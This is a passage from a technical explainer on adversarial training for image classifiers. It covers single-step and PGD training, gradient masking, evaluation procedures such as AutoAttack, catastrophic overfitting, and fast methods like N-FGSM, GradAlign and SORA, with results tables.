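| All images attacked | 41.2 | 25.5 | 19.5 | 16.3 |
| All attacked, with logit pairing | 37.0 | 25.4 | 19.6 | 16.5 |

The released model did best under ten steps and worst under the strongest attack. Logit pairing added 4.1 points when half the training images were clean. When all of them were adversarial, it added 0.2 points, well within the sampling error, and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Removing the clean images from training added more points than logit pairing did.

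Mixed batches are therefore a likely reason PGD training had done so badly on ImageNet. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained a plain ResNet-152 only on adversarial images and got 39.2% accuracy against a 2,000-step attack, the same figure Xie and Yuille later reported. The attack started from the clean images in one training batch out of five, so the method didn't depend on a random start every time. Training took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs.

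### The cost of each update

A forward pass computes the network's answer and loss, and a backward pass computes the gradients. Ordinary training needs one of each per update. An attack with K steps adds K more pairs, because every step needs a new gradient:

pairs of passes per update = K + 1

FGSM training needs 2 pairs of forward and backward passes per example, and ten-step training needs 11, or 5.5 times as much computation. If the attack applies to only half of each batch, as in the 2016 recipe, training with a K-step attack needs an average of 1 + K/2 pairs per example, or 6 for ten steps.

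Measured times roughly follow the formula. In Shafahi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, ordinary training took 780 minutes and seven-step PGD training took 5,418. That is 6.9 times as long, compared with the predicted 8.

More steps bring diminishing returns. On CIFAR-100, Shafahi and colleagues raised the number of training steps from two to seven. Accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 17.1% to 22.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 67.9% to 59.9% and training took 2.5 times as long. In Xie and Yuille's all-adversarial training, going from five steps to thirty gained only 3.3 points and took about five times the computation.

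### Reusing gradients

Shafahi and colleagues found a way to avoid most of the extra passes. A single backward pass can produce the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the pixels at almost the same cost as the weight gradient alone. FGSM and PGD training can't take advantage of this, because they finish the attack before they update the weights. "Free" adversarial training does both at once:

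1. Add the current perturbation δ, which is zero at the very beginning, to a batch of images.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and keep both gradients.
3. Update the weights with the weight gradient. Add ε times the sign of the pixel gradient to δ, and clip δ to the budget.
4. Do this m times on the same batch, then carry δ over to the next batch.

To keep the total number of updates the same, training makes 1/m as many passes through the dataset. The perturbation builds up over several updates, as in an iterative attack, but each update uses a perturbation computed with slightly older weights. Repeating a batch too often also reduces clean accuracy.

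The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8.

| Training | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 | 0.0 | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5 | 33.9 | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.8 | 41.2 | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0 | 46.8 | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.9 | 46.3 | 785 |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.3 | 45.8 | 5,418 |

With m = 8, free training took about a seventh as long as seven-step PGD training. Its clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower and its robust accuracy 1.0 point higher. The PGD network was Mądry and colleagues' published model, so these small differences may come from other details of training.

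On ImageNet, free training was somewhat less accurate than two-step PGD training. At a budget of 4, a ResNet-50 trained with m = 4 was 60.2% accurate on clean images and 31.8% accurate under PGD-100. Two-step PGD training gave 64.1% and 36.3% but took 3.5 times as long. Some of the saved time can go toward training a larger network. A ResNet-152 with free training reached 64.4% and 36.0% in about 30% less time than the ResNet-50 with two-step PGD.

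How much time free training saves over FGSM training depends on how long free training runs. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the two took almost exactly the same time. PGD with few steps is also still used for large networks. The ImageNet models trained for *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used three steps, which takes four pairs of forward and backward passes per update.

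## Testing whether the measured robustness is real

Single-step adversarial training left the 2016 ImageNet networks vulnerable to iterative attacks, but Kurakin and colleagues argued that an attacker without access to the model would find this hard to exploit. Iterative attacks transferred poorly between models, and the adversarially trained networks resisted the single-step attacks that transferred well. Kurakin and colleagues called this "indirect robustness" against black-box attacks.

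### The transfer rates behind the argument

To measure transfer, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio used one network, the source, to alter 1,000 test photographs at a budget of 16, then ran the altered photographs through another network, the target. The transfer rate is the share of successful attacks on the source that also fool the target. They used two copies of Inception v3 that started from different random weights, a third Inception v3 with a different activation function, and the newer Inception v4. The table gives the transfer rates in percent. Where a cell has two figures, each copy of Inception v3 served once as the target.

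| Attack | Transfer rate, two copies of Inception v3 | Transfer rate, all pairs | Target's error on all altered images, two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56 and 58 | 47 to 59 | 52 and 52 |
| Basic iterative | 46 and 41 | 30 to 46 | 51 and 50 |
| Iterative least-likely class | 13 and 15 | 9 to 15 | 32 and 35 |

The last column includes the roughly 22% of images that these networks misclassify without any attack. By that measure, the basic iterative attack did almost as much damage as FGSM because it fooled the source network on more images. Only the iterative least-likely-class attack transferred very poorly.

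A bigger gap in the argument is that all four networks were trained without adversarial examples. Kurakin and colleagues knew that their adversarially trained network resisted single-step perturbations computed from its own gradient, and assumed it would also resist those computed from other networks' gradients.

### Two ways to reach a low training loss

Tramèr, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2017) tested that assumption in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* and found it wrong. Kurakin and Goodfellow were two of the three researchers who had made the 2016 argument.

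Their explanation starts from the training loss. FGSM training minimises the average loss on FGSM images, and a flexible enough network can bring that close to zero in two very different ways:

- **Robust minimum:** L(x_FGSM, y) ≈ max L(x + δ, y) ≈ 0. No change within the budget does much harm.
- **Degenerate minimum:** L(x_FGSM, y) ≪ max L(x + δ, y). Harmful changes exist, but the FGSM step doesn't find them.

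The training loss is equally low whether the network is robust or has only learned to weaken the attack used in training, so the developer cannot use it to tell the two cases apart. The second case, a degenerate minimum, is possible because the same weights determine both the network's answers and the attack that trains it. If the loss curves sharply close to each training image, the gradient there is a poor guide to the loss 8 or 16 pixel levels away, and the attack becomes harmless.

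This is gradient masking, which can also come from the design of a defence, for instance if it adds random noise or includes a step that has no derivative. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call that kind "obfuscated gradients" in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They found that seven of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference relied on them. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

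### Measurements on the 2016 network

Tramèr and colleagues compared Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained Inception v3 with an ordinary one. They report error rates, so lower figures in the last two rows mean more robustness. Those rows use the least-likely-class step as the attack, with a budget of 16.

| Measurement | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after a single step, as a share of the loss after an iterative attack | 19% | 7% |
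| Cosine between single-step and iterative perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average length of the gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Error when the attack uses the network's own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Highest error when the attack uses another network's gradient | 43.8% | 36.3% |

The first row is the approximation ratio. The true maximum loss can't be computed, so the ratio compares the single step with an iterative attack instead, and the real ratios may be lower. The cosine is 1 for two perturbations in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The two attacks' perturbations were only weakly aligned even in the ordinary network, and they were almost unaligned after adversarial training. A flatter loss around each image doesn't explain the single step's weakness, because the gradient was larger after adversarial training, but it pointed in the wrong direction for finding the highest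 loss nearby.

The transfer results are the most direct evidence. The adversarially trained network had a clean error of 22.0%. A step along its own gradient raised the error to 26.6%, while a step computed on an ordinary Inception v4 raised it to about 36%. Steps computed on three other networks gave errors between 35.2% and 35.9%. An attacker with full access can also use another network's gradient, so the 26.6% can't be a fair measure of white-box robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 network had also been more vulnerable to steps computed on another network than to steps along its own gradient, though on a much smaller scale.

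Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network were also weak against other networks. Inception v4 had an error of 39.2% on adversarial images computed on the ordinary Inception v3, but only 31.1% on those computed on the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training had therefore made the network's gradient a poor source of single-step perturbations, as well as making the network better able to withstand them.

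Iterative attacks transferred less well than FGSM in the new tests, which supports one premise of the 2016 argument. The argument's mistake was to infer from white-box results that the network could resist single-step attacks generated on other models.

### An attack with a random first step

If the loss is misleading only very close to the image, an attacker can move a short distance away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues did this with a random step:

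x′ = x + α · sign(N)

x_adv = x′ − (ε − α) · sign(∇L(x′, t))

Here N is normal noise and t is the least likely class. The FGSM version changes the minus sign to a plus and replaces t with the true label. The attack still needs only one gradient. With ε = 16 and α = 8, the random step uses half of the allowed perturbation and the gradient step uses the other half. The table compares error rates on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and includes two versions of a larger network, Inception-ResNet v2.

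| Network | Single step | Random step, then gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6 | 80.0 | 86.3 |
| Inception v3, adversarial | 26.6 | 64.8 | 58.3 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 50.7 | 56.3 | 69.9 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarial | 21.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |

The random step made the attack stronger on every network, and much stronger on the adversarially trained Inception v3. On that network, starting with a random step worked even better than starting with a gradient step, so the gradient at the clean image was worse than no information. The results for the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet were less extreme.

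Adding the random step to the attack also removed the contradiction in the transfer results. The adversarial Inception v3 now had an error of 64.8% on images made with its own gradient and at most 34.0% on images from other networks, as expected, since a model's own gradient normally produces the stronger attack. Tramèr and colleagues also tried a random step in training, but an early attempt on MNIST gave only 18.0% accuracy under PGD-20.

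### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues addressed this by taking some of the training attacks from other networks. Before training, the developer freezes the weights of a few networks that have already had ordinary training. The adversarial images for each batch then come from one randomly chosen network, either a frozen one or the one in training. The network in training can't weaken the attacks from frozen networks by changing its own gradient.

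The table gives error rates at a budget of 16. The last column shows the worst of 20 transfer attacks, computed on networks not used in training.

| Network and training | Clean | Own least-likely-class step | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3, adversarial | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two frozen networks | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
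| Inception v3, ensemble with three frozen networks | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarial | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

Ensemble training cut error under the worst transfer attack by about 7 points and raised clean error by 0.4 to 2.2 points. Adding a third frozen network gave very little extra protection against transfer attacks, and error under single-step attacks computed on the trained network itself rose from 30.0% to 43.3%. Tramèr and colleagues attribute that rise to the smaller share of training attacks that came from the trained network, a quarter instead of a third.

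The method can take little computation per batch, because the developer can compute the frozen networks' gradients in advance. But it converged more slowly, and the Inception v3 networks needed 280 passes through the data, compared with 187 in 2016, partly because the batches were smaller.

Ensemble training gave no useful white-box robustness. Error rates under iterative attacks and the random-step attack were about the same as for the 2016 network. But ensemble training clearly reduced masking. The approximation ratio rose from 7% to 13% with two frozen networks and to 18% with three, which is almost the level of an ordinary network. A network can therefore have an informative gradient and still be easy to fool. Similarly, Athalye and colleagues found no obfuscated gradients in Na and colleagues' defence, which also trains on perturbations from another network, but reduced its CIFAR-10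 accuracy to 15% at a budget of about 4.

The method did well for its time against attacks written by outsiders. The Inception-ResNet came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, with an average accuracy of 95.3% on photographs the organisers had chosen to be easy. The eventual winner, which used a different defence, also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% under some of the submitted attacks. This is a good reason to report the worst result as well as the average.

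### Telling leaking from masking

Label leaking and gradient masking both cause a single-step test to overstate a network's robustness, and one network can have both problems. Only leaking requires an attack that uses the true label. In the earlier two-class example, an attack that used the classifier's own prediction leaked no label, but at the full budget it stepped past the smaller changes that would have caused an error.

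The 2016 ImageNet network is an example of this, since both its training and the tests above used the least-likely-class step. Tramèr and colleagues also found masking on MNIST, where they used the predicted label to avoid leaking. One network had an error of 3.7% on FGSM digits computed on itself and 29.3% on those computed on another network. That experiment separates masking from leaking less cleanly, because a good MNIST network predicts the true label for about 99% of digits.

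Masking can develop well into training. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, followed a CIFAR-10 network through FGSM training. After 4,000 updates, FGSM and PGD raised the loss by similar amounts at a budget of 8, but after 60,000 PGD raised it far more. With PGD training, the two attacks stayed close throughout. (Masking is also the end state when a network suddenly collapses during single-step training.)

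| Symptom | Leaking | Masking |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM is higher than clean accuracy | Typical | Unusual without leaking |
| A label-free single step does much more harm than FGSM | Typical | Possible |
| A label-free step from another network does more harm than the network's own | Not a sign of leaking | Typical |
| A random first step makes a label-free attack much stronger | Not a sign of leaking | Typical |
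| Accuracy rises as the budget grows | Possible | Possible |
| Accuracy collapses under an iterative attack | Typical | Typical |

Two changes to the FGSM test, made one after the other, separate the causes of misleadingly high accuracy. The first repeats the earlier check for leaking by replacing the true label, while still using the network's own gradient, to see whether accuracy falls. The second keeps the new label but computes the step on a different network. If accuracy falls again, the network's own gradient was hiding harmful changes to the input.

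Rounding can also cause masking, by making a very confident network's gradient exactly zero. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy was 81.30% on clean images, 79.67% under their version of PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss, and 40.22% under the full AutoAttack set. Dividing the network's class scores by a constant, which changes none of its answers, made PGD much more effective. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports the same problem in classifiers for voting data, so it is worth checking how many gradient entries are exactly zero before running any attack.

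### An evaluation procedure

The tests below are ordered from least to most computation. They should all use the same images and perturbation budget, and the developer should record the result for each image.

1. **Label-free single step.** Attack with the least likely class or a random class, with and without a random first step. Repeat at several budgets.
2. **Transfer attack.** Compute single-step and iterative attacks on an ordinary network with a different architecture, and on a second network trained with the same defence.
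3. **PGD with many steps and restarts.** Start each run from a random point within the budget. Double the number of steps until accuracy stops falling.
4. **AutoAttack.** Run the standard version without changing its settings.

A developer can stop early if a quick test breaks the network, but if the network does well in an early test, the later ones are still needed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used set of guidelines, includes the doubling rule and recommends checking that transfer attacks succeed less often than white-box ones.

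Running an attack for more steps can't replace restarting it. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), running PGD for 100 steps lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluation with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%. That evaluation used only 1,000 images, so its sampling error is about ±3 points, but Croce and Hein later measured 54.92% on the full test set with AutoAttack, which is also below 57.2%.

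One of the PGD variants in AutoAttack maximises

−(z_y − the largest other score) / (largest score − third-largest score)

where z_y is the network's score for the correct class. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so an overconfident network can't defeat the attack through rounding. The standard set uses a version that aims at nine wrong classes in turn. In Croce and Hein's main comparison, this attack was never as much as 12 points worse than the best of the four, while each of the others failed by more than 50 points on at least one network. Pan and Yao still used AutoAttack in their 2026 benchmark of fast training methods, alongside PGD and another test called CR Attack.

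When a defence involves randomness, each gradient depends on the random draw, so the attack should average many gradients at every step. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), a defence that cleans images before classification, cites evidence that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of defences built on diffusion models. Its main tests instead use 200-step PGD with 20 gradients per step.

### When two results contradict each other

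Suppose that a network is 70% accurate under white-box PGD and 60% accurate under a transfer attack. PGD must have missed harmful changes on at least 10% of the images. The network is no safer against an attacker with white-box access, who can use the transfer attack's images too. Its robust accuracy is at most 60%, and it could be lower, since the two attacks may succeed on different images. The figure to report is the share of images classified correctly under both attacks, which could be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

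The same reasoning applies to any pair of tests. If a single-step attack does more harm than PGD, PGD has got stuck or has a bad setting. If more steps or restarts lower accuracy, the earlier run stopped too soon. If a search without gradients beats one with them, the gradients are misleading. Athalye and colleagues list several of these as signs of masking. They also list an attack that fails on some images despite having no limit on the size of the perturbation, and random sampling that finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.

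Finding no sign of gradient masking is weaker evidence than finding one. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied a defence that adds random noise inside the network and had shown none of the signs listed by Athalye and colleagues. On 100 ImageNet classes at a budget of 4, the noise raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attack averaged 25 gradients per step, accuracy fell to 44.50%, lower than without the noise. PGD-based training also needs checking, because TRADES can mask gradients with some combinations of batch size, learning rate and β, according to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research.

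### Feature scattering, before and after AutoAttack

In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, Zhang and Wang (2019) designed a single-step training method to avoid label leaking. Its attack changes the pixels in a batch of images so that the network's internal features for the altered batch become less similar to those for the clean batch, which requires no labels.

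On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, Zhang and Wang's feature-scattering network had 90.0% accuracy on clean images and 70.5% under PGD-20, compared with 44.9% under PGD-20 for a PGD-trained network. With 100 PGD steps, the feature-scattering network's accuracy was still 68.6%. It also passed the transfer test, with at least 88.7% accuracy on adversarial images made using an undefended network and at least 79.8% on those made using a second feature-scattering network. Zhang and Wang concluded that training had not ended in a degenerate minimum.

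Two of their own results suggested that the measured robustness was too high. Replacing the cross-entropy loss with the difference between the class scores lowered accuracy under a 100-step attack from 68.6% to 60.6%. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, going from 20 to 100 PGD steps lowered accuracy from 62.9% to 52.0%, so the shorter attack had stopped much too soon.

Croce and Hein then ran AutoAttack on the released feature scattering network for CIFAR-10 and measured 36.64% accuracy. The gradient-free Square Attack lowered accuracy to 59.12%, further than their PGD variant with the cross-entropy loss, which gave 64.42%, and this is one of the contradictions that point to masking. The variant that aims at nine wrong classes caused most of the remaining fall, giving 37.29% by itself. Two networks from *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, which shares both its authors with the feature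 scattering paper, fell from 58.6% to 29.35% and from 66.9% to 26.93%, so its seven-step results for different training labels also need a stronger test. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network scored 44.04% in the same evaluation, 7.4 points more than feature scattering.

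## Starting the attack from a random point

A random first step makes single-step attacks more effective against networks whose gradients are misleading near the clean image. It can also make FGSM training work. Tramèr and colleagues had tried this on MNIST without success, and most researchers already considered FGSM training ineffective when Wong, Rice and Kolter presented a version that worked, in *Fast is better than free*.

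### One step from random noise

The method handles each batch as follows:

1. Draw a random number η for every pixel value, uniformly between −ε and +ε, and add it to the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the noisy image, using the true label.
3. Move every pixel by a step of size α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip the total change to between −ε and +ε, then update the weights on the result.

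In one line, the perturbation is

δ = Clip( η + α · sign(∇ₓL(x + η, y)) )

Each update takes about as much computation as in plain FGSM training.

The idea of a random start came from "free" adversarial training, which starts each new batch from the perturbation left over from the previous one. That perturbation was made for different images, so there is little reason to expect it to be a good starting point. Wong and colleagues guessed that any nonzero start would do. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8, using 50-step PGD with ten restarts as the attack.

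| Training | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image, step 8 | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12.4 |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation, step 8 | 86.02 | 42.37 | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8 | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10 | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16 | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.38 | 46.18 | 20.9 |
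| Seven-step PGD | 82.46 | 50.69 | 68.8 |

They recommended a step of 10 levels, or 1.25ε. They described the method as being as effective as PGD training, which is true compared with Mądry and colleagues' published network, whose robust accuracy was 45.8%. But the seven-step PGD network they trained themselves was 4.6 points more robust than the one trained with their method, and took 5.7 times as long to train.

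Much of the speed came from two techniques that Wong and colleagues borrowed from competitions in fast ordinary training, neither of which is specific to FGSM. The learning rate rises and then falls once over the whole run, and the arithmetic uses half the usual number of bits. With these techniques, FGSM needed 15 passes through the data and about 6 minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy, while PGD and free training each needed about 17 minutes.

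On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 took 12.1 hours to train on four graphics cards. At a budget of 2, it was 60.90% accurate on clean images and 43.43% accurate under PGD. At a budget of 4, these figures were 55.45% and 30.18%. Free training gave nearly the same robustness (43.28% and 31.08%) but took 52.2 hours, or 38.8 with the faster arithmetic. Its clean accuracy was 3.5 points higher at the smaller budget and 5.0 points higher at the larger.

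FGSM training had produced false robustness before, so Wong and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on any attack. For small MNIST networks, they used mixed-integer programming to determine whether any change within the budget causes a mistake. At a budget of about 26 levels, networks trained with random-start FGSM had an exact robust accuracy of 96.8%, and those trained with PGD had 96.7%. No better attack can lower these figures, but the calculation is too slow for larger networks.

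Their version also differs from the one that had failed, in which Tramèr and colleagues split the budget equally between the noise and the gradient step, so that each pixel changed by the full budget or not at all. Over ten MNIST runs at a budget of about 77 levels, that method averaged 34.58% robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Using uniform noise over the whole budget raised the average to 72.92%. Adding a full-sized gradient step raised it to 86.21%, with a standard deviation of under one point.

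### Catastrophic overfitting and a quick check for it

Two rows of the CIFAR-10 table show 0.00%. Wong and colleagues found that robust accuracy in those runs had reached a reasonable level, then dropped to zero within a couple of passes through the data, while the network kept getting better at classifying FGSM images. They named this catastrophic overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a network does well on its training data and badly on new data, but here robust accuracy collapses on the training images too.

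In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) later trained a CIFAR-10 network with plain FGSM at a budget of 8, and the change was abrupt. Around the 23rd pass, the network's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so training would have seemed to be going very well to anyone tracking only FGSM accuracy.

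At the end of each pass through the training data, Wong and colleagues run five-step PGD on a single batch of training images. If accuracy under this attack has suddenly dropped, they stop training and keep the earlier weights. With their batches of 128, the attack takes 640 gradient computations, compared with 100,000 for a pass of FGSM training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. An accuracy of 40% measured on 128 images has a sampling error of about ±8 points, which is far too large for comparing two methods but small enough to detect a fall to zero.

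Stopping early preserves part of the robustness. The network trained from the clean image ended with 38.86% robust accuracy instead of zero, and the one trained with a step of 16 ended with 40.38%. However, their clean accuracy was about 71%, roughly 15 points below that of the completed runs, probably because training stopped while the learning rate was still high. The check is therefore more useful for detecting the loss of robustness than as a training method.

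### The random start and the size of the change

An example with one pixel partly explains why noise should help. Suppose the budget is 8 and the pixel's gradient is positive wherever the random start puts it.

With a step of 8, half of the starting points are at or above zero, and clipping leaves all of those at +8. The other half end between 0 and 8, at 4 on average. The average change is

½ × 8 + ½ × 4 = 6 levels, or 0.75ε

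With the recommended step of 10, every start above −2 ends at +8, which is five-eighths of them. The rest end between 2 and 8, at 5 on average:

⅝ × 8 + ⅜ × 5 = 6.875 levels, or about 0.86ε

In general the average is α − α²/(4ε). It reaches the full 8 levels at a step of 16, where every pixel ends at the edge of the budget regardless of its starting point. The random-start network also collapsed at this step size.

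Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that this shrinkage is the main thing the random start contributes. FGSM's linear approximation is better over shorter distances. They measured size by the root mean square instead of the average,

ε · √( 1/3 + (α/ε)²/2 − (α/ε)³/6 )

which is 7.1 levels for a step of 10. If size is what matters, plain FGSM with a step of 7 and no noise should do equally well. It did: robust accuracy at a budget of 8 was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for plain FGSM with the usual step of 8. These are averages over five runs, all with early stopping.

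Wong and colleagues had offered another explanation, that a random start exposes the network to changes of every size up to ε instead of only the extremes. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network on ten-step PGD but pushed every pixel change to exactly +8 or −8 at the end of the attack. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD. So the intermediate sizes can't be essential, at least when the attack has several steps to find a harmful combination of extremes.

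The random start also worked only for a narrow range of perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10 it raised the largest safe budget from 6 levels to 9, but at 10 robust accuracy was 0%. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, robust accuracy was already 0% at 8.

### Penalising gradients that change direction

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy targets the linearity directly. They define gradient alignment as the average of

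cos( ∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y) )

over the images and over uniform random noise η within the budget. It is 1 when the gradient points the same way everywhere in the neighbourhood, in which case FGSM finds the worst change exactly. In the run that collapsed around the 23rd pass, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single pass. Their training method, GradAlign, adds a penalty for misalignment to the FGSM loss:

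L(x + δ, y) + λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y) ) ]

GradAlign's penalty doesn't use the size of the gradients. At a budget of 16, GradAlign gave an average robust accuracy of 28.88%, with a standard deviation of under one point. Penalising the size of the gradients instead gave 13.64%, with a standard deviation of 11 points.

Training with GradAlign takes about three times as long as with FGSM, because the penalty contains gradients and reducing it requires the gradient of a gradient. The extra time is hard to justify at a budget of 8. GradAlign reached 47.58% robust accuracy, against 45.10% for the random start, but two-step PGD reached 48.43% and needs only 1.5 times as many forward and backward passes as FGSM. The penalty is more useful at a budget of 16, where the random start scored 0% and two-step PGD averaged 9.92% because some of its runs collapsed.

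### Wider noise without clipping

If smaller perturbations were the only way to avoid collapse, adding more noise would be a bad idea. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, found the opposite. Their method, N-FGSM, draws noise from twice the budget and leaves out the clipping:

x′ = x + η + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x + η, y)), with η uniform between −2ε and +2ε

They treat the noise as data augmentation, like flipping or cropping an image, and start the attack from the noisy image as if it were the original. They therefore see no reason to clip the result around the clean image.

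In the one-pixel example, the start now lies between −16 and +16, and the final change lies between −8 and +24. Half of the changes exceed the budget. On average, the pixel moves the full 8 levels in the direction of the gradient. Clipping would reduce the average to 4 and leave a perturbation made up mostly of noise.

The root-mean-square change is 12.2 levels, compared with 8 for plain FGSM and 7.1 for the random start. The method with the largest perturbations therefore collapses least, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation doesn't predict. Their experiment still shows that shrinking the perturbation is enough to prevent collapse at a budget of 8, but noise can do more than shrink the perturbation.

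De Jorge and colleagues varied the noise and the step separately on CIFAR-10, again at a budget of 8. Each cell gives robust accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Noise range | Step 6 | Step 8 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±4 | 44.14 (85.52) | 47.93 (81.54) | 0.00 (82.81) |
| ±8 | 44.44 (85.03) | 48.16 (81.57) | 49.68 (77.32) |
| ±16 | 44.44 (84.49) | 48.12 (80.58) | 49.77 (76.49) |

In the runs that don't collapse, wider noise hardly changes robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by about a point. But it makes a larger step safe, and a larger step raises robust accuracy while lowering clean accuracy. Noise of ±8 with a step of 10 is Wong and colleagues' recipe without the clipping. The clipped version scored 46.08% robust and 84.05% clean in the same experiments. Removing the clipping added 3.6 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 6.7 points, so the gain in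 robustness came partly from giving up clean accuracy.

The next table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at several budgets, with each network trained and tested at the same one.

| Training | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 67.1 | 56.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random start | 66.1 | 54.9 | 46.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GradAlign | 67.1 | 56.3 | 48.1 | 40.8 | 34.5 | 26.6 |
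| N-FGSM | 67.1 | 56.6 | 48.1 | 41.6 | 36.4 | 27.7 |
| Ten-step PGD | 68.3 | 58.9 | 51.3 | 45.0 | 39.9 | 32.2 |

At budgets of 4 and 6, plain FGSM does as well as any other single-step method. Above that, N-FGSM matches or slightly beats GradAlign in about a third of the time. Ten-step PGD stays ahead, and its lead grows with the budget. AutoAttack lowers N-FGSM's robust accuracy (to 44.4% at 8 and 19.0% at 16) but doesn't change the pattern.

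N-FGSM also avoided collapse at budgets of 20 and 24, where clean accuracy fell to 51.6% and 40.2%. On SVHN at a budget of 12, de Jorge and colleagues had to widen the noise to three times the budget. For a larger network, they had to widen it to four times the budget on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 16, and shorten the step on SVHN at budgets of 10 and 12.

The ImageNet results are less clear. At a budget of 6, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's random-start network collapsed to 0.1% while plain FGSM kept 20.6%. De Jorge and colleagues found the reverse, with plain FGSM at 0.08%, the random start at 16.5% and N-FGSM at 17.1%. The groups used different training schedules, and training at this scale took too much compute for many repeated runs. A developer working near that budget on ImageNet can't rely on either result and should run the PGD check.

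### Setting the step size from the curvature

*SORA*, published in June 2026, keeps the random start and the single step but adjusts the step length during training. It is designed to work on new datasets without retuning. It uses second-order information, meaning how quickly the gradient changes, which takes almost no extra computation to obtain.

Let g be the pixel gradient at the noisy image, p its sign, and g′ the pixel gradient at the finished adversarial image. Along the direction of the step, the slope of the loss is p·g = ‖g‖₁ at the start (the sum of the absolute gradients) and p·g′ at the end. Their ratio is

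r = p·g′ / ‖g‖₁

If the loss is linear, r is 1. If the loss bends at a constant rate, the slope falls in a straight line, and the loss peaks where the slope reaches zero, at a distance of

α / (1 − r)

Suppose the step was 8 levels. A ratio of 0.5 means half the slope was left, so the peak was at 16. A ratio of −1 means the loss was falling as steeply as it had risen, so the peak was at 4 and the step overshot it.

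SORA keeps a running average v of this ratio and sets the maximum step to 5.1/(1 − v) levels, capped at 2ε. It draws a separate step for each pixel, uniformly between zero and that maximum, and doesn't clip the result to the budget. The backward pass that updates the weights can also supply g′ with little extra computation, as in free training. The estimate comes from earlier batches, so it is slightly out of date, but the weights change little between updates.

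On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, the maximum stayed at its cap of 16 for almost the whole run, so SORA is close to N-FGSM there, but with narrower noise and a random step that averages 8 levels. The adaptive part matters on harder data. The table gives the paper's main comparison at a budget of 8 on PathMNIST (small pictures of tissue samples) and a hundred-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
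|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 36.54 | 0.42 | 15.98 | 0.00 |
| N-FGSM | 74.86 | 1.90 | 49.38 | 15.52 |
| SORA | 84.88 | 35.54 | 57.26 | 18.56 |

N-FGSM's 1.90% shows that its stability on CIFAR-10 doesn't carry over to every dataset, even at an ordinary budget. Every method in this table used one fixed group of settings. The SORA paper also reports a search for better settings for several competing methods, which found none that worked on PathMNIST without a large loss elsewhere.

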